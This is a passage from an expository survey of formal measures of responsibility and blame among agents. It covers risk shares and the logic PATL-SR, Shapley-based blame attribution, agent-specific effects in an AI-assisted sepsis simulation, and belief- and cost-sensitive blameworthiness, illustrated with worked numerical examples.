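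In other games an agent's habits make no difference to how the risk is divided. Suppose that, of the two agents who collide if both go for the ball, agent 1 skips 90 percent of the time and agent 2 only 10 percent. The probability of a collision is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Either agent could remove the whole risk by always skipping, so $v$ is 0 for each agent alone, and each gets a share of 0.045. This even split improves on the passive degrees, which were 0.89 for the cautious agent and 0.01 for the reckless one, but it still doesn't assign more responsibility to agent 2. The baseline always has the other agents doing their best, and if agent 1 had done its best, agent 2's rushing would have been harmless.

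### Unavoidable risk and acceptable risk

Subtracting the unavoidable risk solves a problem with the strategic definitions. Under Baier and colleagues' theory, even a tiny risk that nobody could remove cleared everyone of forward responsibility. With the subtraction, such a risk only lowers the total responsibility by the same amount.

The measure also needs no threshold for acceptable risk. Alice can drive home from the party with an accident risk of 0.05 or take a taxi with a risk of 0.01. Her share is 0.04 if she drives and 0 if she takes the taxi. Under the threshold definition of Gladyshev and colleagues, she bears no responsibility even if she drives, provided the threshold is strict enough.

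For the two chemical plants, the yearly risk of contamination was 0.01 if neither stored the dangerous substance, 0.04 if one did and 0.10 if both did. If both store it, each has a share of 0.045. If only one does, that plant has a share of 0.03 and the other has none. Under the threshold definition, with a limit of 0.03, both were jointly responsible.

A regulator who has set a risk threshold can use it to decide whether someone broke a rule. A share of avoidable risk, such as 0.04, isn't enough for that, because someone still has to decide how much is too much. *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold* (2025) presents a logic for stating such thresholds in one-shot games, with an efficient procedure for checking them.

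Anglo-American law gives some support to measuring how much an act raised a risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defendants aren't liable for a harm if their act didn't make it more likely, even if the harm would not have happened without the act. When courts divide liability among several wrongdoers, one factor is how strong each one's causal connection to the harm is. But courts do this after a harm has occurred, whereas Alice has her share of 0.04 even if she gets home safely.

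### A strategy profile and a single crash

Mu and Najib call their measure "backward" responsibility, but it evaluates a strategy profile rather than a single play. If both cars brake half the time, their shares are 0.28 and 0.08. Suppose that on one occasion car 1 brakes and slides, car 2 keeps going, and they crash. The shares are still 0.28 and 0.08, although only car 1 did what it should have done.

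An investigator who knows what the cars did could use those actions as the profile, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The shares then become 0 and 0.08, so at least the right car has the larger share. This doesn't always work in longer games, because an agent may act differently on two visits to the same state, and no memoryless strategy does that with probability 1.

Even at the junction, the result doesn't take into account that the investigator knows car 1 slid. Car 2's 0.08 is the 0.2 chance that car 1 slides multiplied by the 0.4 chance that car 2's brakes would have held. Given that car 1 did slide, car 2 had a 0.4 chance of preventing this crash by braking, assuming the two cars slide independently.

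### The logic PATL-SR

To let software check statements about shares, Mu and Najib define PATL-SR, an extension of PATL with operators for expected reward and responsibility. They also use it to look for equilibria among agents that pay a penalty for their shares. A responsibility formula has the form

$$\langle A\rangle\,\mathbf{D}_{\le d}[\mathrm{bCR}_i(\vec{\sigma},\psi)],$$

where bCR stands for backward counterfactual responsibility. It means that, under the profile $\vec{\sigma}$, agent $i$'s share of responsibility for $\psi$ within the coalition $A$ is at most $d$. If neither car brakes and $A$ contains both, the formula with $d = 0.3$ is true of car 2 and false of car 1.

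In PATL's probability formulas, $\langle A\rangle$ means that the coalition $A$ has some strategies that guarantee a result. But in a responsibility formula the profile is already given, and $A$ only determines which agents divide the risk, assuming everyone outside it does their best. If $A$ contains only car 1, and car 1 keeps going, its share is $0.6 - 0.12 = 0.48$ instead of 0.64. A company could use this to compare its own vehicles, assuming all other traffic behaves as well as possible.

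To find agent $i$'s share, the algorithm goes through every coalition $J$ within $A$ that does not include $i$:

1. Keep the strategies of $J$ and $i$ as they are, and find the lowest probability of $\psi$ that everyone else can achieve.
2. Do the same while keeping only the strategies of $J$.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first, multiply by the Shapley weight for $J$, and add the result to a running total.

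(The printed algorithm leaves a factorial out of the weight. Anyone who followed it literally would get 0.24 for car 1 instead of 0.64 when neither car brakes.)

Each minimisation solves a Markov decision process, since the agents who are free to choose share one objective. This is easier than checking a guarantee in a concurrent game, where Kwiatkowska and colleagues have to solve a small game between the coalition and its opponents in every state at every step. The main computational burden is the number of coalitions. With twenty agents, there are 524,288 coalitions to consider for each agent, and so more than a million minimisations.

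The program can handle these one at a time and keep only the running total, so it needs little memory. Mu and Najib conclude that checking a PATL-SR formula is in PSPACE, the same bound as for the logic without responsibility.

Outcomes with deadlines cause a subtler problem. Mu and Najib's definition allows only memoryless strategies, but the standard algorithms they rely on find the minimum over strategies that can count steps, which can be lower than the minimum over memoryless strategies.

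Suppose a technician can either service a pump each night, which has a 10 percent chance of breaking it at once, or skip the service, which makes it certain to break the following night. The outcome is a breakdown within two nights. The best memoryless strategy is to service the pump every night, which gives a probability of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. A technician who counts the nights can reduce this to 0.1 by servicing the pump on the first night and skipping the second, because the breakdown caused by skipping comes after the deadline. If she services the pump on both nights, her share is 0 by the definition and 0.09 by the algorithm.

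## Blame as a share of lost performance

Blame can be measured as a share of avoidable risk when an outcome, such as a crash, either happens or doesn't. But teams can also fail by degrees, as when delivery robots bring fewer parcels than they could have. For such cases, *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares ways of assigning blame by dividing among a team's members the gap between the best result the team could have achieved and the result its behaviour leads to.

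### How much each group could have gained

They model the team as a multi-agent Markov decision process, which is a concurrent stochastic game in which all agents share one reward. The reward $R(s,a)$ depends on the state $s$ and the joint action $a$. Each agent follows a policy, another name for a memoryless strategy. The expected return of a joint policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a_t)\Bigr],$$

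where the discount factor $\gamma$ (0.99 in the experiments) makes later rewards count for slightly less. If the agents follow $\pi^b$ and the best joint policy is $\pi^*$, the team's inefficiency is $\Delta = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^b)$.

The marginal inefficiency of a group $S$ is the amount by which it could have raised the return by switching to its best policy while everyone else carried on as before:

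$$\Delta_S=\max_{\pi_S}J(\pi_S,\pi^b_{-S})-J(\pi^b).$$

For example, suppose two robots must lift a crate that is too heavy for either alone. At a signal, each robot lifts or waits, and the team earns 1 if both lift and 0 otherwise. If each lifts half the time, the expected return is 0.25, so the inefficiency is 0.75. Either robot could have raised the return to 0.5 by always lifting, so each has a marginal inefficiency of 0.25. Removing the rest of the inefficiency would have required both robots to change.

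### What a method should satisfy

Let $\beta_i$ be the blame that a method assigns to agent $i$. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider seven properties:

- Validity: the agents' total blame is at most $\Delta$.
- Efficiency: the total is exactly $\Delta$.
- Rationality: no group gets more blame than it could have gained, so $\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\le\Delta_S$ for every $S$.
- Symmetry: equal contributors get equal blame, as in the Shapley axioms.
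- Invariance: agents that add nothing get no blame (the null-player axiom).
- Contribution monotonicity: an agent's blame depends only on what it would add to each group, and doesn't fall if all those amounts rise or stay the same.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent's blame doesn't rise when, with the others fixed, it switches to a policy that does at least as well.

Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced performance monotonicity so that agents have no reason to avoid improving. A method that never blames anyone has every property on the list except efficiency, so we also have to consider how much blame a method assigns.

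### Five methods

Max-efficient rationality assigns as much total blame as the rationality condition allows. It solves a linear programme that maximises the sum of the $\beta_i$ subject to one inequality for each group. Each robot gets 0.25, which leaves a third of the gap unassigned. The solution isn't always unique. If either of two identical agents could have closed the whole gap alone, the method may blame both or only one of them, so it doesn't guarantee symmetry.

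Marginal contribution sets $\beta_i=\Delta_i$, which also gives each robot 0.25. It has performance monotonicity because the best an agent could do against the others doesn't depend on its current policy, so any improvement in that policy reduces $\Delta_i$ by the same amount. But it lacks validity, because if either of two agents could have closed the gap alone, it blames each of them for the whole gap.

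The Shapley value uses $\Delta_S$ as the value of a group. A robot that joins first adds 0.25 and one that joins second adds 0.5, so each gets 0.375 and the shares add up to the whole gap. These shares violate rationality, since neither robot could have gained more than 0.25 alone. With a reward of $-1$ for a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, and no discounting, Shapley shares equal those of Mu and Najib. The Shapley value is the only method with efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. It lacks performance monotonicity because a change in one agent's policy also changes how much the others could have contributed. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove with a small two-agent game that no method combines performance monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and invariance.

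The Banzhaf index, originally a measure of voting power, averages the same contributions but gives every group equal weight. It agrees with the Shapley value when there are two agents, but with more agents the indices can add up to more or less than $\Delta$.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose their own method, average participation. They call an agent pivotal if joining at least one group would raise that group's $\Delta_S$. The method divides each group's $\Delta_S$ equally among its pivotal members, then averages over all $2^n-1$ non-empty groups. Each robot gets $(0.25+0.375)/3$, or about 0.21. The total blame is the average of $\Delta_S$ over all these groups, so it never exceeds $\Delta$ and is often much smaller.

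When an agent improves, $\Delta_S$ falls for every group that includes it. Its blame under average participation therefore also falls if the same agents remain pivotal, but it can rise if they don't. Suppose the return is 0, agent 1 alone could raise it to 1, agent 2 alone could raise it to 0.1, and together they could raise it to at most 1. Agent 1's blame is $(1+0.5)/3=0.5$. Now agent 1 switches to a policy that raises the return to 0.1, and agent 2 alone can't raise it any further. Agent 2 is no longer pivotal, so agent 1 takes all the blame for the pair's gap, and its blame rises to $(0.9+0.9)/3=0.6$ even though the return is higher.

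| Property | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Efficiency | no | no | yes | no | weaker form |
| Rationality | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Symmetry | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contribution monotonicity | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
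| Performance monotonicity | no | yes | no | no | weaker form |

Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that there is no single best method, because the properties conflict and their importance depends on the case.

### Teams that have to coordinate

To see how the methods handle coordination, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated four agents, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, who move through a graph with two levels. In each step, all four simultaneously choose the upper or lower level. The team earns 1 if the agents who choose the lower level have a combined weight of at least 1, 7, 9 or 10, depending on the version, and loses 1 otherwise. Every agent always chooses the upper level, so at least one, two, three or four agents, respectively, would have to switch for the team to earn 1.

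Any group could have closed either the whole gap or none of it, so the total blame follows directly from the weights. As a multiple of $\Delta$, it is:

| Weight needed | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

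When two or more agents have to change together to improve the outcome, max-efficient rationality and marginal contribution blame nobody. This responsibility void is a bad one because the team could have avoided the entire loss. Average participation always blames someone, but when all four agents have to change, it assigns only a fifteenth of the gap because only one of the fifteen possible groups could have improved anything. Someone who looked only at the total blame might mistake a badly coordinated team for a nearly perfect one.

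The Shapley value also gives the most useful information about individuals here. When a group needs a total weight of 7 to succeed, it must include agent 4, which gets 7/12 of the blame. Agent 3 gets 1/4, and the other two get 1/12 each.

### An agent with a wrong model of its partner

A second simulation tests performance monotonicity. Two agents control one figure that has to cross an 8 × 8 grid. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. Ordinary cells carry a penalty of 0.01, slightly bad cells 0.02 and dangerous cells 0.5. Agent 1 chooses the moves but sometimes misjudges the penalty for bad cells. Agent 2 can override it with the best move, for a penalty of 0.05. They act simultaneously, so agent 2 has to rely on a model of what agent 1 tends to do.

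Triantafyllou and colleagues varied the accuracy of agent 2's model of agent 1. Agent 2 does best for the team when its model is correct, so a method with performance monotonicity should assign it the least blame in that case. Marginal contribution and average participation did this, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index assigned it less blame when it acted on certain false beliefs about agent 1. Max-efficient rationality matched marginal contribution, though only after Triantafyllou and colleagues broke ties by assigning agent 2 as much blame as possible.

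### Blame when policies are uncertain

The methods so far require the agents' policies to be known, but an investigator usually has to estimate them from records. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add a requirement named after the English jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A method for uncertain policies is Blackstone-consistent if it never gives an agent more blame than the original method would give with the true policies. The investigator is assumed to know only a set of plausible policies that includes the true ones.

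To apply this to the two robots, suppose the investigator knows that robot 2 lifts half the time. Robot 1 does too, but the investigator estimates 40 percent and can say only that the true figure lies between 20 and 60 percent. There are several ways to calculate Shapley blame:

| Calculation | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True policies | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Best estimate | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
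| Plausible policies with the highest return | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Lowest plausible blame for each robot | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Simpler lower bound | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Using the best estimate exaggerates both robot 1's blame and the total. Assuming that the agents follow the plausible policies with the highest return guarantees that the total is not too high, but it can still be unfair to one agent. Here, this means assuming that robot 1 lifts 60 percent of the time, which increases the performance lost to robot 2's failures and raises robot 2's blame from 0.375 to 0.40.

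To guarantee Blackstone consistency, Triantafyllou and colleagues find the lowest plausible blame for each agent separately. The two figures of 0.30 in the table therefore use incompatible assumptions about robot 1 (60 percent for its own blame, 20 percent for robot 2's), but neither exceeds the true blame. This minimum is hard to compute in larger games, so in the experiments they use a lower bound. For each group, they subtract the highest plausible return without the agent from the lowest plausible return with it. This keeps the guarantee but assigns even less blame.

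The other methods need similar changes. The Banzhaf index uses the same bound with different weights. Marginal contribution becomes the lowest plausible return the agent could have achieved by doing its best, minus the highest plausible return of the team's actual behaviour. Max-efficient rationality uses similarly cautious estimates of every group's $\Delta_S$. Average participation does too, and counts an agent as pivotal only if its Blackstone-consistent Shapley blame is positive.

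Triantafyllou and colleagues tested these versions in both simulations by adding errors to the agents' policies. The best-estimate approach usually over-blamed agents, and did so more as the errors grew. The Blackstone-consistent version of the Shapley value never over-blamed them, but the total blame it assigned fell. It also took longer to compute, at about 92 seconds on a laptop in the graph simulation, compared with about 2 seconds when the policies were known.

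Of the methods adapted for uncertainty about agents' policies, average participation gave results closest to those it would give if the policies were known, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. The contrast between average participation and the Banzhaf index was similar but weaker. The paper treats this as a general tendency for methods that assign more blame to be less robust to uncertainty.

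The evidence for this tendency is limited. The test adds up absolute differences in blame, so a method that assigns little blame leaves less room for error, and one that always assigns none is perfectly robust. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality also don't fit the pattern well. They can assign very little blame even when policies are known, yet they were the least robust. Their adapted versions assigned no blame even for small errors.

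Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that Blackstone consistency also has a drawback, since agents that get too little blame face smaller penalties and may have less reason to behave well. The guarantee protects agents from extra blame when the investigator is uncertain about their policies, but it could also reward them for making those policies hard to learn.

### Results and rules

All five methods judge policies only by their results. Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate the drawback with two drivers who collide at an intersection. The first was driving below the speed limit and would probably have avoided the accident by speeding. The second ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the accident by acting differently. Judged by results, the first driver deserves more blame, although only the second broke the law. Triantafyllou and colleagues regard rule-based blame as a complement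 to their approach, since applying rules strictly can mean ignoring serious consequences.

Like Mu and Najib's risk shares, the five methods assess policies rather than a particular run. Triantafyllou (2023), in *Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, gives the example of traffic lights with separate controllers. The 2021 methods can divide among the controllers the extra time that drivers should expect to wait, which is a case of what he calls forward-looking responsibility. If one driver waits far too long on a particular day, assigning responsibility requires a causal method based on what happened. He calls this backward-looking responsibility.

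### Effects that travel through other agents

A later paper, *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023), studies how one action leads to a particular result when other agents react to it. In its main example, an AI system recommends treatments for a simulated patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override them. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C, the patient died, and a calculation shows that recommending E would probably have saved the patient. This might be because E is a better treatment, or because the clinician would have overridden E and chosen something better still. In the second case, the calculation is a poor guide to the quality of the AI's advice.

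To separate these explanations, they measure the part of the effect that passes through the clinician:

1. Suppose the AI had recommended E, let everyone react, and record what the clinician would have done from then on.
2. Go back to the actual case, in which the AI recommended C.
3. Keep all the AI's actual recommendations, but make the clinician act as recorded in the first step. The change in the probability of survival is the clinician-specific effect.

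An older technique, path-specific effects, compares only two scenarios. It can miss the clinician's influence if, for instance, the clinician ignores the AI's advice and takes over only when the patient's condition becomes critical. Removing the treatment's effect on the patient would then also remove the clinician's reason to step in.

In simulations of failed treatments, 9,197 alternative actions would each have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. Even when the simulated clinician trusted the AI fairly often, close to 40 percent of the AI's actions in this group had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. The large effect of an AI's action can therefore depend heavily on how someone else would have responded. The clinician-specific effect shrank as the clinician's trust increased, because a clinician who rarely overrides the AI has fewer chances to change the result.

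Such calculations again depend on an assumption about hidden noise that can't be tested from observed frequencies. This assumption, noise monotonicity, is that the possible results can be ordered so that more noise never leads to a result earlier in the order. In a separate test with six agents and a known causal model, small errors in the estimated policies did little harm, but some wrong orderings led to large errors.

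*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the total effect of an action into a part that passes through the agents' later actions and a part that passes through changes in the environment. In one failed treatment, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. Giving vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, instead would have had an 82 percent chance of success. If the clinician and the AI had then acted as they would have after that change, but the change had not directly affected the patient's state, the chance of success would have been about 37 percent. Letting the change affect the patient as well adds the remaining 45 percentage points.

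The Shapley value divides the first part between the clinician and the AI. This could reduce the blame on a clinician who has never worked with this version of the AI, and who might be expected to foresee how a treatment affects the patient but not how the AI would respond. On that basis, the calculation assigns the clinician 73.5 percent of the blame for the decision. The other 26.5 percent reflects the AI's likely responses. That share isn't automatically the AI's fault, because the calculation shows only how the decision has its effect.

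The Shapley value is useful here because agent-specific effects don't sum to the agents' joint effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions in the sepsis simulation, the sum of the clinician's and the AI's effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95 percent.

The method is less suitable for agents that only give instructions. In another simulation, a language model directed two robots. When one robot picked up the wrong object, the language model changed its instructions and the robot delivered the object elsewhere. The method credited the entire effect through agents to the robot and none to the language model, because the model couldn't act on the environment directly. By the same reasoning, a planner that only gives instructions would always score zero, however much the other agents relied on its instructions.

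### Removing agents from a team

Recent work on teams of language models often uses a simpler test called leave-one-out, which changes or removes one agent and leaves the others unchanged. It resembles marginal contribution but doesn't compare the agent with its own best policy. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compares leave-one-out with the Shapley value and two variants of it: the Owen value, which respects a given grouping of the agents, and the Myerson value, which takes into account which agents can communicate with each other.

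*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that leave-one-out can fail when agents duplicate one another's work. In one case, a reference calculation gave three roles contributions of 3, 11 and 0, while leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and 0. If every agent has an identical copy, removing any one agent changes nothing because its copy can do the same work. Marginal contribution had the opposite problem in the graph simulation, where one agent's improvement achieved nothing unless others improved too. Both methods missed what the agents did together because they changed only one agent at a time.

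## Blame that depends on knowledge and intention

Shares of avoidable risk and of lost performance depend on what agents did and what they could have achieved, but not on what they knew. Suppose three drivers each hit a cyclist because their brakes failed. The first had ignored a warning light for a month. The second driver's car had passed an inspection that morning. The third also had no warning, and he could have missed the cyclist only by steering off a bridge. All three played the same causal role, but most people would blame the first driver far more than the other two.

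Several definitions try to capture such differences by comparing an agent's choice with its alternatives, given what the agent believed, or should have believed, before it acted. Some also consider what the agent would have had to give up to make a better choice.

### Blame as expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern start from their degree of responsibility, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other changes needed to make an action decisive. An agent usually doesn't know this degree when it acts, because it is unsure about the facts or about how the world works. The degree of blame is the agent's expected degree of responsibility:

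$$\text{blame} = \sum_{s} P(s)\cdot(\text{degree of responsibility in situation } s),$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability the agent gave to situation $s$ before acting.

This removes the arbitrary difference between the ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. If each thinks he has a one in ten chance of having it, each has blame 1/10. The blame is the same for any number $m$ of live bullets. If all ten men fire, each has an $m/10$ chance of firing a live bullet, and anyone who does has degree of responsibility $1/m$, so the expected degree is still 1/10.

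Blame and responsibility can also differ completely. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has a blank gets blame 0 even if his bullet kills the prisoner. If he fires a blank but is certain that he has the only live bullet, he gets blame 1.

The degree of blame depends on which beliefs we use. The doctor who unknowingly gave a fatal drug to a patient with high blood pressure has blame 0 by the beliefs he held when he gave it. But a lawyer might argue that he should have read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure, and his blame is high by the beliefs he would then have had. We could also use his beliefs after the death, which made him suspect the drug. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of these sets of beliefs as relevant.

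### The cost of doing better

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) make blame also depend on how much the agent would have had to sacrifice to act differently. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death, even though Tom's survival depended entirely on Bob's choice.

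For an agent that took action $a$, they first calculate how much less likely the outcome $\varphi$ would have been under another action $a'$, according to the chosen beliefs:

$$\delta_{a,a'} = \max\bigl(0,\; P(\varphi \mid a) - P(\varphi \mid a')\bigr),$$

where $P(\varphi \mid a)$ is the probability of $\varphi$ if the agent does $a$. They then reduce this figure if $a'$ would have cost more than $a$:

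$$db(a,a') = \delta_{a,a'}\cdot\frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),\,0)}{N}.$$

Here $c$ is the expected cost of an action, which can include effort, time and danger, and $N$ is larger than any of the costs. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest value of $db(a,a')$ over all alternatives $a'$. A large $N$ makes cost almost irrelevant, while an $N$ just above the cost of Bob's life brings his blameworthiness close to 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of $N$ is somewhat subjective and depends on the situation.

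### Mistaken beliefs at the icy junction

Suppose neither car brakes at the icy junction, so they crash. Let $q$ be the probability car 2 assigned to car 1 failing to stop, and $h$ the probability it assigned to its own brakes holding. By its beliefs, the risk of a crash was $q$ if it kept going and $q(1-h)$ if it braked. Ignoring costs, its blameworthiness is the difference, $qh$.

| What car 2 believed | $q$ | $h$ | Blameworthiness |
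|---|---|---|---|
| the truth: car 1 will keep going, and its own brakes hold 40 percent of the time | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| car 1 will keep going, and its own brakes always hold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| car 1 will brake, but may slide | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| car 1 will certainly stop | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

In every row both cars kept going and the brakes were equally bad, so car 2's share of the avoidable risk stays at 0.24. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame varies in the same way as blameworthiness here. A crash requires both cars, so car 2's choice is decisive whenever they crash and its brakes would have worked.

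Car 2 is more blameworthy if it was wrongly confident in its brakes, because it believed that braking was certain to prevent the crash and still didn't brake. The same belief might excuse an earlier decision, such as setting out without winter tyres, but the game starts at the junction and doesn't include that decision. If car 2 had braked and slid, its blameworthiness would be 0 whatever it believed about its brakes, because keeping going would have been no safer.

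The cost of braking can lower these figures further. Suppose $N = 10$ and braking has a cost of 1 unit of lost time. With correct beliefs, car 2's blameworthiness falls from 0.4 to 0.36. If car 2 was carrying a patient to hospital and braking had a cost of 8 units, its blameworthiness falls to 0.08.

### What an agent intends

Blameworthiness doesn't depend on intention. Under the formula, someone who diverts a runaway trolley to save five people, knowing that it will kill one person on the other track, is fully blameworthy for that death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention separately, assuming that agents maximise expected utility. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that thing. The person who diverted the trolley would have done so even if the one person were going to survive, and so did not intend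 the death.

By this test, a car that keeps going to save time doesn't intend a crash, because it would brake if braking saved as much time. A car that kept going in order to hit the other would intend the crash, even if its beliefs about the risks were the same.

The rough version fails when either of two goals would be enough to motivate the action. For example, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, but would have planted it to kill either one alone. Making the bomb harmless to just one of them would not change his mind, so under the rough version he intends neither death. The full definition solves this by using a smallest set of effects that together motivated the action. Only the best result the agent thought possible then counts as intended, so a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation did not intend the death.

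Whether an agent intended an outcome can depend on how the modeller describes the case. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley stops because it hits the person on the side track. The person at the lever intended only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, but intended the death if a single variable represents both.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate parts of moral responsibility and don't say how to combine them. This matters when the parts give different results, as in an example based on Frankfurt's. Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. Jones caused the death and intended it, but his blameworthiness is 0 if the beliefs used to assess it make Black's success certain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, partly because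 such certainty is unrealistic. But it means that a willing killer would not be blameworthy, because someone else had made sure the victim would die.

### Dividing the blame of a group

The same problem arises without a schemer like Black. Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. All of them overfish, and the fish die out. Each correctly expected many others to overfish, so each had almost no effect on the outcome and has almost no blameworthiness. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) address this problem by first assigning blame to groups.

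A group's blameworthiness depends on how much it could have lowered the probability of the outcome by coordinating, and is reduced by the cost of coordinating. The formula is the same as before, but compares probability distributions instead of actions. One distribution describes what would happen without coordination, and another describes what would happen if the group coordinated, for example by paying for sensors to monitor everyone's catch. If the fishermen share no language and could hardly coordinate, the group's blameworthiness is low.

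The Shapley value then divides the whole group's blame among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern justify this choice on the grounds that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity together.

They illustrate this with a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Everyone agrees that it should pass, but members 1 to 5 vote no and it fails. Member 1 believed that each of the others had a 60 percent chance of voting yes. She also believed that $n$ members could raise these chances by $5n$ percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of $100n$, and that changing her own vote would cost another 2,000.

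By her beliefs, pressure from all seven would have raised the bill's chance of passing by 0.453 at a cost of 700. With $N = 5{,}000$, the value that reproduces the published figures, the group's blameworthiness is $0.453 \times 0.86 = 0.390$. Other members' beliefs, costs or votes give different results:

| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's blame | Member's own blame |
|---|---|---|---|
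| 1 | – | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | changing her own vote would cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | pressure adds only $3n$ points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 5 | the others had only a 40 percent chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Pessimism reduced each fisherman's blame to almost nothing, but it makes member 5 more blameworthy than member 1, because the group had more to gain from pressure. Member 6 gets some blame despite voting yes, because she could have put pressure on the others. The figures in the last column are not shares of a single total, because each is calculated from a different member's point of view. To divide a fine among the members, a court would need to choose one set of beliefs and costs for all of them.

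At the junction, suppose the cars have correct beliefs and could have coordinated without difficulty. Car 1 could have lowered the crash probability by 0.8 alone, car 2 by 0.4 alone, and both together by 0.88. The Shapley shares are therefore 0.64 for car 1 and 0.24 for car 2, the same as their shares of avoidable risk. They match because averaging over all orders gives the same result whether agents are added one by one to those who keep their strategies, as in Mu and Najib's calculation, or to those who change them, as here. If we instead use car 2's false belief that its brakes always hold, the shares become 0.4 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2.

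### Knowing how to prevent it, and knowing that it will happen

Naumov and Tao use yes-or-no definitions and study their logic. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018), they call a coalition blamable for an outcome if it happened and the coalition had a strategy that would have prevented it. They give axioms that are enough to prove every statement about blame that holds in all one-shot games of this kind. One axiom implies that if a crash was fatal, anyone blamable for the crash is also blamable for a fatal crash, even if they could not have foreseen the death, because this version leaves out knowledge. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2019) adds degrees of blame to such a logic and bases them on the cost of sacrifice.

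Naumov and Tao (2021), in *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games*, bring in knowledge and distinguish two ways of being responsible:

- An agent is blamable for an outcome if it happened and the agent knew beforehand of an action that would have prevented it.
- An agent sees to an outcome if it knows, when it acts, that its action makes the outcome unavoidable, and did not already know that the outcome was unavoidable whatever it did.

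A firing squad whose members all shoot shows the difference:

| Execution | Is each shooter blamable? | Does each shooter see to the death? |
|---|---|---|
| a single shooter | yes | yes |
| several shooters, all with live rounds | no | yes |
| several shooters, at least one with a blank, and nobody knows who | no | no |

With several live rounds, no shooter can save the prisoner alone, but each knows that firing will kill him. An American military procedure from 1947 called for eight rifles, of which one to three held blanks. With one blank, each shooter has a seven in eight chance of firing a live round, but because he can't be certain, he is not individually responsible under either definition. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is 1/8 for each shooter with or without the blank, which seems to better describe men who all knowingly took part.

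Naumov and Tao prove that blamability can be defined in terms of seeing to it. An agent is blamable for an outcome if the outcome happened and the agent saw to it that it did not see to the opposite. In other words, the agent knowingly passed up a chance to rule the outcome out. Seeing to it cannot be defined in terms of blamability, because knowing who is blamable isn't always enough to tell whether the chosen action guaranteed the outcome. *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes* shows that in games with several steps, neither notion can be defined in terms of the other.

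### Excuses in longer tasks

De Giacomo and colleagues take the viewpoint of one agent and study outcomes that unfold over time. Everything else, including the weather and any other agents, is the agent's environment. The agent knows only a specification of what the environment may do, which includes no probabilities.

An earlier version of the work, *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024), defines what counts as an excuse. Passive responsibility is again the but-for test, now applied to the agent's strategy with the environment's strategy held fixed. An agent is inexcusably responsible if a strategy that would have avoided the outcome also does at least as well as the chosen one against every environment the specification allows.

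Suppose a robot should ensure that a plant is watered exactly once a day, and it might rain. The robot waters the plant in the morning, and rain waters it again in the evening. The robot is passively responsible for the failure, because it could have avoided it by leaving the plant alone. But it has an excuse, since watering in the morning would have been right on a dry day. If the robot had watered the plant twice itself, it would have no excuse, because that plan fails whether or not it rains.

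A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy does at least as well in every allowed environment and better in some. An agent always has such a strategy, and using it avoids inexcusable responsibility, but the agent can't always avoid the risk of ordinary passive responsibility.

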